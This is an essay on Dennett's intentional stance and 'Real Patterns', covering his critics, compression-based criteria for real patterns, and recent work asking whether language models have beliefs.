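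Dennett could say that people differ from calculators in how rich and varied their behaviour is. That does not answer Taylor's point about mattering, because we can predict a chess computer by supposing that it wants to save its queen, whether or not it would mind the loss. But the point is much stronger for pain than for belief. A woman can believe that Lima is the capital of Peru without caring at all, so a theory could leave out mattering and still be right about what makes it true that she believes this.

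Searle called his commentary "The realistic stance". He had long distinguished the intentionality of minds from that of words and machines. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody wrote it to remind herself to buy milk. Her thought of milk does not get its meaning from anyone else, and Searle held that such *intrinsic* intentionality is the genuine kind. Dennett had devoted a chapter of the book to arguing that nothing has it. On his view, human thoughts too get their content from elsewhere, from the purposes for which natural selection shaped us. Their disagreement thus went beyond which things have beliefs. Searle thought Dennett had described only how we treat things *as if* they had beliefs, while Dennett denied that there was any further fact to describe.

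### Realists on centres of gravity

Fred Dretske wanted meanings to have a causal role in behaviour, and he asked Dennett for an unqualified realism. His commentary, which Dennett later quoted, argued against Dennett using his own comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity. Dretske was a realist about centres of gravity because the earth's pulls on all the parts of the moon add up to one resultant force, which acts through a point. He presumably saw no reason to doubt that beliefs are real either, if they are the same sort of thing.

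Peter Smith, reviewing the book in a newspaper that August, argued from the opposite premise. He thought the claim that the earth and the moon attract each other as two points was strictly false but accurate enough for many calculations. Dennett, he said, could not say the same of claims about beliefs, because Dennett insisted that someone who takes the intentional stance sees a real pattern that physicists miss. If those claims only approximated a truth that physicists could state better, they would not describe such a pattern.

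Smith's objection identifies a weakness in the comparison. Dretske's objection is easier for Dennett to accept, but it gives Dretske less than he wanted. The resultant force sums the separate pulls and exerts no pull beyond them. If beliefs are real in that sense, the woman's belief about rain sums up a great deal about her without being a separate cause of her reaching for the umbrella. William Lycan, who also wanted plain realism, titled his commentary "Dennett's instrumentalism", using a label that Dennett had just called a tactical error.

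### Newell's knowledge level

Newell already thought the intentional stance was useful, because he had proposed something very like it himself. His presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *The Knowledge Level* (Newell 1980), started from the fact that engineers describe the same computer at several levels. They speak of voltages and currents at the circuit level, and of symbols and operations on them at the program level. Each level has its own laws, which an engineer can use without knowing how the level below works. A programmer, for example, need not know what voltage represents a 1.

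Newell argued that there is another level above the program, at which the system contains knowledge and its behaviour follows the principle of rationality that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. A designer who describes a machine at this level says what it knows and wants but not how it stores or uses the information. Dennett's player describes the chess computer this way when she predicts its next move.

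Dennett's stance is something an observer takes, whereas Newell held that a computer's levels are facts about the machine and would exist even if nobody described it. Newell also admitted that the knowledge level is radically incomplete, since much of what a system does, including many of its mistakes, makes sense only at a lower level. Dennett had said much the same about the boy at the lemonade stand.

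Newell returned to the comparison in *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988), which suggests that someone could keep nearly everything in Dennett's account of prediction and drop the talk of an observer's choice. But Newell thought that symbols inside the system realize its knowledge, so his realism about the knowledge level committed him to a claim about the machinery that Dennett avoided. Newell's position is still less demanding than Fodor's, because the symbols need not match the agent's knowledge item by item.

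### Stich's three outcomes

Stich's commentary begins by helping Dennett. He thought that until recently there had been no good answer to one argument against Dennett's view, Fodor's "only game in town" argument applied to the success of folk psychology. Fodor could explain that success by inner sentences and formal rules for manipulating them, whereas neither Dennett nor anyone else had seriously proposed another mechanism that could make its predictions come out right. Because Fodor's hypothesis was "the only straw afloat", Dennett's resistance to it looked perversely unscientific.

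Stich thought connectionist models had changed the situation by simulating behaviour that nobody had previously known how to simulate without inner sentences and rules. They also showed *graceful degradation*, as brains do. If a network loses a few units, its performance usually gets a little worse, whereas a program that loses one of its rules may fail completely. Stich agreed with Dennett that it was too early to say how well connectionists would explain human thought. But the argument required only that there were now many possible mechanisms, most of them hardly explored, so nobody had to accept Fodor's for lack of an alternative.

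This answers the argument from lack of alternatives, but it gives no positive reason to think that Fodor was wrong. Stich then asked what would become of Dennett's own milder realism, according to which statements about beliefs are true because the intentional stance predicts well, even though Fodor is wrong about the brain. He considered three ways in which the science might turn out:

1. Theories with inner sentences and rules prove better than connectionist ones. Fodor wins, this time because his theory is the best available and not because it is the only one.
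2. Connectionist theories prove best, but belief-desire theories reduce to them fairly smoothly, as some theories in chemistry reduce to physics. Fodor wins again, because states are no less real for being reducible to something else.
3. Connectionist theories, or something like them, prove best, and nobody can find a plausible reduction. Folk psychology is then mistaken about what exists, and there are no beliefs or desires.

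As Stich read him, Dennett thought any reduction would most likely fail but did not want to become an eliminativist. Dennett gave two reasons. The first was that we will have to keep talking about beliefs in court and in everyday life until other people come to share the eliminativists' view. Stich replied that the law still calls some events "acts of God", and atheists can use the phrase without compromising their convictions. Dennett's second reason was that folk psychology, though flawed, has tremendous predictive power. Stich answered with a point from Churchland's commentary, *The ontological status of intentional states: Nailing folk psychology to its perch* (1988). Discredited theories have usually had considerable predictive power too, or nobody would have accepted them. Stich ended by inviting Dennett to explain how his realism differed from eliminativism.

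The comparison with acts of God is weaker than it seems, because a judge can replace "act of God" with "a natural event that nobody could have prevented" and still decide every case the same way. There is no similar replacement for "she believed the gun was unloaded", which may determine whether a killing was murder. This does not prove that beliefs exist, but it shows that people who talk about them are doing more than repeating a traditional phrase.

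Stich's list also makes Dennett's position harder to defend than it should. In *True Believers*, Dennett had expected some loose version of the inner-sentence hypothesis to prove correct. If it did, he could still hold that having beliefs consists in being predictable as a rational agent, and that inner sentences are what make humans predictable in this way. Fodor would then be right about human brains but might still be wrong about what belief is.

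The more important question is whether ascriptions of belief and desire can still be true if no reduction succeeds. When a designer says that a chess program "wants" to get its queen out early, no part of the program corresponds to the want, yet a programmer can explain exactly why the remark predicts its play. The remark therefore seems to be true and explicable without such a part. Stich could answer that astronomers can also explain why sailors find their way by an imaginary sphere of stars, though no such sphere exists. The two cases differ only if the designer never claimed that the program had a part corresponding to the want. Fodor and Stich thought that people do make claims of that kind when they talk about beliefs, and Dennett thought they did not. In 1996 Stich himself gave up the inference from a failed theory to the nonexistence of beliefs.

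### Monkeys and mechanisms that are too simple

Dennett answered his commentators in *Science, Philosophy, and Interpretation* (1988). Bennett quotes two passages from it about the evidence for an ascription, which are easiest to understand against the background of work on animals. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and when Seyfarth, Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of the leopard call with no leopard about, the monkeys ran into the trees. In 1983 Dennett had ordered the possible explanations of such a call by how much thought they attribute to the caller. The monkey may want to give the others a belief, or it may only want to send them up the trees. Bennett later considered these two alternatives. The monkey may also have no relevant beliefs or desires and simply make that noise whenever a leopard alarms it, which Dennett called *zero-order*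 intentionality.

Dennett wrote in 1988 that in a zero-order case, what seemed explicable by belief and desire "turns out to have a deflated interpretation". He added that confirming "a much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against the more elaborate ascription. This is a good answer to anyone who thought he let people ascribe beliefs wherever they liked. On this account, further experiments may show that a researcher is wrong to say that the monkey wants to warn its companions.

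The answer also qualifies the précis, whose abstract calls any predictable system an intentional system "whatever its innards". If a simple mechanism can refute an ascription, then some facts about the innards matter. Dennett can reconcile the two claims by stressing "simple". The Martians who follow every particle on Wall Street have a mechanical account of the stockbroker, but it is too complicated to count against his having beliefs, whereas a single connection between the sight of a leopard and a certain noise does count against the monkey's having them. This would not satisfy Taylor, since nothing need matter to a mechanism, however complicated it is. Nor does it answer Dretske and Stich, who were asking what a well-supported ascription describes. Dennett gave them a fuller answer in 1991, using the idea of a pattern.

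### Evolution and a vending machine

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed further commentary on the précis in later issues. In 1990 the philosopher Ron Amundson, who had taken part in 1988, compared assumptions of perfection in biology and psychology in "Doctor Dennett and Doctor Pangloss". Pangloss is the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had used his name in 1979 to mock biologists who assume that natural selection has made each trait of an animal as good as it could be. Dennett replied in "Dr. Pangloss Knows Best". Beatrice de Gelder's "The matter of other minds" appeared in the same issue, and Dennett replied to it in "Abstracting from mechanism".

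The 1993 round was about whether we can say what an animal thinks without assuming anything about its evolution. Bennett concentrates on an example from the chapter in which Dennett had opposed intrinsic intentionality. A drinks machine in the United States accepts both quarters and a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa. When it takes a quarter-balboa, we say it has made a mistake. After the machine has been moved to Panama and used there for years, quarter-balboas seem to be the right coins and quarters the mistakes, although its mechanism is the same. Dennett held that the wishes of the machine's owners make the difference. He argued that the content of our own thoughts similarly depends on the "purposes" of natural selection.

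Bennett found several faults in this:

- The analogy fails on the surface. What the owners want now has nothing to do with the machine's origins, whereas facts about natural selection are facts about an animal's origins.
- The machine is too simple for it to matter whether it makes mistakes. We can say that it makes none without having to say the same of animals whose behaviour is complex.
- The machine doesn't even resemble something with a goal. If its goal were to take in coins, as Block had once suggested, it would have to do something to get them, and it just stands there. If its goal were to get rid of bottles, either coin would serve and neither could be a mistake.

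The problem of error remains for real animals. Suppose a creature snaps at flies and sometimes catches a scrap of bark blown past by the wind. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark. Dennett thought we could prefer the first description because natural selection favoured the behaviour for catching flies. Bennett proposed looking at what else the creature does. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies, and the bark was a mistake. He also asked how people could have used folk psychology for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

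In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied that he had deliberately chosen a very simple machine so that nobody would think there was a deep fact about which coins were its errors. He challenged believers in deeper facts to say which features of more complicated cases would supply them. Bennett's creature that ignores bark looks like the beginning of an answer. Dennett did not object to Bennett's treatment of food-seeking, but thought it was already covered by his own two rules, to assume rationality and to ascribe no more thought than the facts require. He did not answer the historical question, though perhaps he could have said that people before Darwin also took animals to be well designed and attributed the design to God.

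Another commentator, Jon Ringen, wanted Dennett to choose between biologists who explain away purpose in nature as the result of a mechanical process and a view, which Ringen attributed to Bennett, that purposes are real and irreducible. Dennett refused. He thought that no system, human beings included, does what is appropriate on principle and without fail. Systems only approximate that ideal, some better than others, and he compared the ideal to a frictionless bearing. Natural selection can keep a useful variation only if one happens to turn up. Some engineers are similar. They adopt a good design if it occurs to them and otherwise carry on as before, while other engineers see at once why one design is better than another. Dennett thought there was no exact answer to how sensitive to reasons an engineer would have to be to count as a *real* intentional system.

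### Believing without beliefs

Bennett thought Dennett could avoid much of this trouble by changing his wording. Dennett had written that nothing without a great deal of complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest", and Bennett wanted him to say "a genuinely intentional system" instead. He also advised dropping the word "stance", because it suggested that everything depended on the observer and so made Dennett sound less of a realist than he was. Dennett agreed that there is a fact about whether an animal's behaviour has the right sort of pattern.

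Bennett's other suggestion was about grammar. Rereading the 1988 exchange, he was struck by how often the critics, including Dretske and Stich, asked whether Dennett was a realist about "beliefs and desires". Bennett distinguished whether statements such as "x believes that P" are solidly true from whether there are any such items as beliefs. The nouns might be misleading even if the statements with verbs were true. Similarly, a man may walk with a limp although no doctor could find the limp among the parts of his leg. Dennett had made a related point in 1969 by asking whether voices exist. A singer can strain or lose her voice, but nobody expects a surgeon to find it in her throat.

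This gives Dennett a way past Stich's third outcome. If connectionist theories prove best and nothing in the brain corresponds to separate beliefs, Stich might be right that there are no such things as beliefs, but it would not follow that the woman doesn't believe it will rain. Eliminativists need a further argument to show that the verb "believe" is as defective as the noun "belief". The comparison with phlogiston doesn't provide one, because chemists had no second way of talking about burning that committed them only to a pattern.

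Dennett's 1993 reply does not take up the suggestion. One problem with the suggestion is that some things we say about people seem to need nouns like "belief". We can ask whether Inspector Clouseau's belief about the hotel or his belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler was lying. If there are no separate beliefs, either the question has no answer or we must find another way to ask it. Bennett could reply that Clouseau believed both things and that only one of them explains his conclusion. A realist will want to know what in Clouseau made that one, rather than the other, the explanation.

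## Dennett's 1991 account of beliefs as real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that ascriptions of belief describe a pattern that people can find in one another's behaviour by taking the intentional stance. This account is of little use without a way to tell real patterns from imaginary ones, so he began with an example that does not involve minds.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, which he called frames, labelled A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row, producing five black bars, a pattern Dennett called "bar code". It also added varying amounts of random error, or noise. Frame D is almost perfect. A quarter of the dots in A and C are wrong, yet the bars are still visible. F has so much noise that nobody could see the bars.

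You can send someone an exact copy of any frame by giving the colour of each dot in turn as a 0 or a 1, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this the *bit map*. Frame D can be sent with a much shorter message, such as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and a few others. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

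The cost of a noisy frame lies mostly in recording the exceptions. It takes ten bits to name one dot out of 900, so a plain list of the exceptions is already as long as the bit map when 90 dots are wrong. There is a cheaper method. The sender and receiver can agree in advance on a numbering of all the ways to choose 90 dots out of 900. There are slightly fewer than 2⁴²² ways, so a number of 422 bits is enough to pick out the right one. In general, if a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, the exceptions cost about 900·H(*p*) bits, where H is the *binary entropy*:

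H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| Dots that are wrong | Plain list of exceptions | Cheaper method, 900·H(*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (9 dots) | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10 per cent (90 dots) | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25 per cent (225 dots) | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50 per cent (450 dots) | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The sender must also describe the bars, which adds a little to every figure. At 25 per cent noise, bar code therefore counts as real only if that description takes fewer than 170 bits. At 50 per cent noise, describing the bars makes the message longer than the bit map.

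Naming the frames and sending only a name, such as the letter F, would not shorten messages in general, because the system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of these, so most of the names would be about as long as the bit map.

The same data can contain several real patterns. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives the example of the string 0110111001101110. If we describe it as "01" eight times, ten digits are wrong. If we describe it as "01101111" twice, two are wrong. Counting one bit for each digit in the repeated unit and one for each wrong digit, and ignoring the instruction to repeat, these descriptions take 12 and 10 bits. Both are shorter than the 16-bit string, so both describe real patterns by Dennett's criterion. A better description, which Gładziejewski does not list, is "01101110"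 twice, which gets every digit right and takes 8 bits. The regularity it describes is in the string whether or not anyone notices it.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett moved closer to the case of belief with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. For example, an isolated horizontal row of three on cells becomes a vertical column at the next tick, then a row again, and keeps alternating for ever.

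A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. Using the rule to find where a glider will be after 400 ticks takes 8,800 checks, since at each tick you have to check the 22 cells that are on or next to one that is on. If you know about gliders, you can divide 400 by four and conclude that it will have moved 100 squares. This prediction is riskier, because stray cells may destroy the glider. You are also describing the grid differently, since the cells themselves never move.

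It is possible in principle to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, from gliders and other such groups. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that one design would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would have to be some three kilometres across. Dennett imagined such a machine playing chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move in several ways:

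| What the observer keeps track of | Work needed to predict a move | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | Apply the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ steps | Nothing, because the rule has no exceptions |
| Gliders and similar groups | Follow the groups and work out their collisions | Stray cells break one of the groups |
| Symbols and machine states | Carry out the chess program | Stray cells break the machine |
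| Chess positions and aims | Think of the best move | Stray cells break the machine, or the program plays badly |

To see the chess game on the screen, an observer has to guess that the cells are playing chess and work out which groups of cells stand for which moves, much as a codebreaker tries out readings of a cipher. After that, the patterns are easy to use. Dennett thought that folk psychology saves us just as much effort. We can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but it is hopeless to work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles.

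### Two ways to make bars

If folk psychology picks out a pattern, one can still ask what produces it. Dennett compared the process Fodor proposed to the program that printed the frames. The program followed an exact rule, ten black dots and then ten white, and added noise afterwards. In Fodor's account, inner sentences interact in an orderly way, but memory slips and observers' mistakes partly hide this order from the outside.

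Dennett then made some frames by a different process. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced positions, which gave blurred bars with no edges. Next, he chose three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the colour that most of them had. After many repetitions, the frame had dark bars with fairly sharp edges, although no instruction specified where an edge should go. Close inspection would reveal the difference, because edges in the original frames nearly always fall on every tenth dot, while edges in these frames are sometimes one dot off. But somebody who only wants to organize or predict the dots can reasonably use bar code for both.

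Dennett and Churchland thought that putting a belief into words makes the state of mind sound more definite than it was. Dennett quoted the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had argued in 1957 that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions" and would be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. Dennett thought that evolution and learning tend to produce behaviour that follows good rules, and that these rules need not be written down anywhere.

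Dennett aimed to show that a real pattern need not have a clean copy of itself hidden underneath, and the frames do show that. He did not claim to have refuted Fodor. The frames are less helpful as a model of the mind, because he had built the even spacing of the bars into the scattering, and the second step only sharpened it. Fodor could ask what plays the role of that built-in spacing in people. Dennett had already conceded that evolution does not explain how brains produce sensible behaviour.

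### Ella and her interpreters

Two people can profit from different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the dots in a very noisy frame. Jones predicts them from a bar code pattern and is wrong, say, 25 times in a hundred. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 times in a hundred, but takes longer to calculate. At a dollar a bet and even odds, a hundred bets earn Jones $50 and Brown $90. But if Jones can place two bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones earns $100 to Brown's $90. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that he could not make money from an illusion.

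Dennett then had Brown and Jones bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Each has worked out a full set of beliefs and desires for her. The two sets are broadly similar but differ in places, and each treats as noise some behavior that the other explains. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, with no regularity that either could use to improve. One day Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

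If Ella does kill herself, Brown seems to have understood her better, but Dennett thought this did not follow. Jones can dismiss his failed prediction as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett accepted that the evidence would have swung sharply towards Brown in Ella's last few seconds, but argued that anyone who relied on such details would have left the intentional stance and begun to study her as a mechanism. An interpreter cannot excuse every error. Someone who insists that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to invent a reason why she did, is simply wrong. But Dennett held that two interpretations could both be reliable and compact over the long run and still disagree on a crucial case, with no further fact to settle which of them gave her real beliefs.

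Davidson also accepted Quine's thesis of indeterminacy, but he found it harmless. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, on which 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed because choosing a different scale never changes what weather people expect, whereas Brown and Jones expected different things of Ella.

Dennett seems to be right about Davidson's comparison, but the story does not establish that there was no fact about what Ella intended. A realist can say that she either intended to die or did not, and that the betting record was too poor a guide to show which. Dennett concludes only that if the order in people's behaviour has no exact inner source of the sort Fodor described, there need be no fact about which of Brown and Jones is right. The scoring method also matters, because a tally of bets gives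 a dinner order the same weight as a suicide, and most people would not use such a tally to judge how well someone had understood Ella.

### Five positions on one scale

Dennett arranged the disputants by how real they took the pattern to be:

| Philosopher | Dennett's name for the view | What folk psychology picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Industrial-strength Realism | A pattern of structures in the brain |
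| Davidson | Regular-strength realism | A pattern in behaviour, which rival interpretations describe equally well |
| Dennett | Mild realism | A pattern in behaviour, on which rival interpretations may conflict |
| Rorty | Milder-than-mild irrealism | A pattern only in the eyes of those who see it |
| Churchland | Eliminative materialism | A noisy pattern that neuroscience will replace with a better one |

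Richard Rorty, an American philosopher, denied that any kind of realism could explain why the intentional stance succeeds. Dennett thought that Rorty would have to treat this success as something that users of folk psychology encourage one another to see, and could then not explain how folk psychology differs from astrology. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but no one has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. This is a good argument that folk psychology tracks something real. Two years later, though, Dennett conceded that the label "irrealism" did Rorty's view an injustice. He also called his own label, "mild realism", a tactical mistake, which is nearly what he had said about "instrumentalism" in 1987.

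Dennett argued against Churchland that a more accurate description is not always worth having. He granted that neuroscientists could predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but he thought hardly anyone would give up the intentional stance for a description nearly as long as the bit map. Churchland could reply that this concerns what people find convenient, and that engineers still use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate. Dennett himself cited Newton as an example of a useful oversimplification. He and Churchland disagreed about whether a useful oversimplification describes something real, and the compression criterion settles this in Dennett's favour only for someone who already accepts the criterion.

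### Too many patterns?

Which patterns people notice depends on their senses and training. The bars in frame B disappear if we split its 900 bits into groups of four and write each group as one character, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten. Expert chess players can memorize a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while beginners find both equally hard.

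Haugeland, in *Pattern and Being* (1993), pointed out that Dennett used "pattern" both for something that somebody can recognize and for something that is there regardless of anyone's abilities. Dennett answered that the mathematical definition of randomness unites the two senses, since any series that is not random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognize, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. This keeps patterns objective, but allowing an observer that large places no limit on what counts as a pattern, so the criterion cannot explain why we should take beliefs more seriously than the countless other patterns that nobody will ever use.

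McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that if any pattern is real, they all are, because we can treat any data as the sum of any pattern we like and some amount of noise. Scientists do find many patterns in one set of measurements. In records of sea level, for instance, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to uneven gravity. McAllister objects that we cannot use compression to tell which patterns have a cause, because a pattern with a real cause may shorten the description when there is little noise but not when there is a lot.

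That objection is strong against anyone who wants compression to reveal the causes of the data, but weaker against Dennett, who was asking whether a way of describing some data is better than a bare list. An arbitrary arrangement of dots does not become a real pattern in frame A just because we can list every place where the frame differs from it, since including those differences would usually make the description no shorter than the bare list. The sea-level example also differs from Ella's case because the bulge and the hills add up, so oceanographers can accept both, but nobody can accept both that Ella intends to die and that she does not.

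In 2007 James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion than Dennett's. Roughly, a pattern is real only if it supports predictions that nobody could get with less computation from another real pattern. McAllister objects that this leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, merely for convenience. The criterion would not necessarily settle the choice between Brown's and Jones's interpretations, if neither is simpler and each gets some things right that the other misses.

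### From prediction to causes

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby found a causal power. He was replying to readers of a draft who had concluded that beliefs, on his account, cause nothing, much as a barometer helps us predict a storm but tampering with it won't prevent one. Dennett's example was a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters.

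The example works because the restaurant can change the sign and see what happens, which does more than compress a record of past crowds. Evidence that beliefs are causes must therefore come from experiments like this, such as giving commuters a forecast and counting their umbrellas, rather than from how briefly folk psychology describes behavior. Even then, a realist like Dretske can ask whether a single state with the belief's content brought in each customer, or whether "belief" sums up many smaller causes.

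Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks that the Game of Life is a misleading model of real patterns because the computer running the game causes everything that happens in it, so gliders are "not genuinely causal". Gliders also appear in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept that something exists when several independent methods detect it. Beliefs do better on this test, since what a woman says, what she packs and how she bets are fairly independent signs that she expects rain. These signs are all behaviour, though, and a strict follower of Ladyman might also want evidence from her brain.

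### Stricter standards

Haugeland also thought a stance is more than a convenient way of seeing things. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he held that objects of a given kind have to meet certain standards, and that someone who takes a stance commits to enforcing them. In chess, a piece that moved diagonally would not be a rook. For beliefs, the standard is rationality. When somebody seems to have beliefs that make no sense together, an interpreter must try to explain this away and, if that fails, give up the interpretation.

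On this view Jones cannot dismiss Ella's suicide as noise but has to find out what went wrong, and the answer might favour Brown. That seems closer to how people behave after misjudging a friend. But *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs. Haugeland therefore needs a looser standard of rationality, as Dennett did, and that would again allow Jones some excuses.

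Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak to support realism, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels below them. In 2021 the philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a criterion that addresses this relation directly, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short computer program can do the interpreting.

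The chess player in the Game of Life would pass this test, because one short set of rules translates groups of gliders into moves throughout the game. Someone could also claim that the clouds are playing chess, and pair each arrangement of clouds with a position on the board. But the translation program would need a separate entry for every arrangement, so it would already contain the whole game and the clouds would contribute nothing.

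Millhouse's criterion concerns a system's internal states but does not require sentences among them. The small network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained might meet it for the proposition that dogs have fur, because a short program can feed in the coded proposition and read the output, even though no single part of the network stores it. The criterion could also give a reason to prefer Brown's account of Ella to Jones's that does not depend on who won more bets, if a short program could get Brown's account from the states of her brain and only a very long one could get Jones's. If both programs were equally short, Dennett's indeterminacy would remain.

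## How the dispute returns in arguments over language models

A language model is a network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, like the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained on sixteen propositions. That network had 68 connections, whereas Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has about seventy billion adjustable numbers. Users may say that a language model thinks a file is in the wrong folder or wants to finish the job, because this helps them predict what it will do next.

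Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore taken up the 1980s arguments again, with evidence that Dennett and Fodor lacked. Researchers routinely ask a language model the same question a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts, read the state of every unit in its network, and alter some of those units. Nobody could run such tests on the woman with the umbrella.

### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

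In a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman summed up a view descended from Dennett's, that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote this definition and measure how well such predictions work. They used cases in which a model has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a claim is true, such as that a patient has chronic kidney disease or that a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. For each case, they separately asked the model three questions about how likely the claim was to be true and thirteen that called for a decision.

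Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets. In one prompt, the instruction was to say yes if the chance was above one third. In another, missing a real case counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that gained two points if the claim was true and lost one if it was false. If the claim has probability *p*, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. The other two prompts set the same threshold, so a system that has a degree of belief and follows its instructions should switch from no to yes at the same point in all three.

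Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single hidden number, the degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for wordings and subjects not used to fit the method, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, and those models often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the choice was framed as a bet.

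This is close to what Dennett described in *Real Patterns*, since one number can replace sixteen answers if we accept a little noise. The design also avoids Quine's circle, in which we can't work out what someone believes without knowing what they want, because the experimenters mostly set the stakes themselves. As a result, they tested only the ascription of beliefs, and only for single yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

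They also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If we ascribe beliefs to any system whose behavior they help us predict, then two people using the same model may be talking to systems with somewhat different beliefs.

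### Quasi-beliefs and the whole hog

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to talk about language models without settling whether they believe anything. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour lets us interpret it as believing that p. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. His proposal is very nearly Dennett's position of 1971, though Dennett saw nothing to gain from a special word such as "belief-analogues". The new word is still useful, because two programmers who disagree about whether a model has beliefs can agree that it quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and can expect it to choose its commands accordingly.

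Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. Dennett could answer that anyone who knows ELIZA's short list of rules can predict its behavior better from them. Congdon's more serious objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if we tell it to play a villain. Congdon thinks that something so easily displaced is a prediction tied to its context, not a psychological state. Chalmers had expected complaints about instability. He thought a consistent core is enough for us to interpret a model, even if it is too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them.

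Much of what a model does can also be explained by imitation rather than by beliefs and desires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about consciousness, points out that when an animal behaves as if it is in pain, we don't suppose that it learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain. Developers do train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. Block made a similar complaint about his lookup-table machine, whose good sense was that of its programmers. But a language model cannot work as his machine does. On Block's figures, a table would need 10¹⁵ replies just to answer the judge's first remark, and Llama 3.3 70B has fewer than 10¹¹ parameters, so it must work out its replies somehow. Knowing that it learned by imitation does not tell us how it does this, just as knowing that a child learned to talk from its parents does not tell us whether the child believes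 what it says.

Searle's shopping list, which gets its meaning from the person who wrote it, has a counterpart in this debate. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier and only passes on meaning that people put into its training texts. They defend this view even for sentences that nobody has written before. They then raise a difficulty. A model can make up a name and use it for something new, so no earlier writer can have given the name its reference. This would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions, and an interpretationist can say that it does without requiring any particular kind of inner state.

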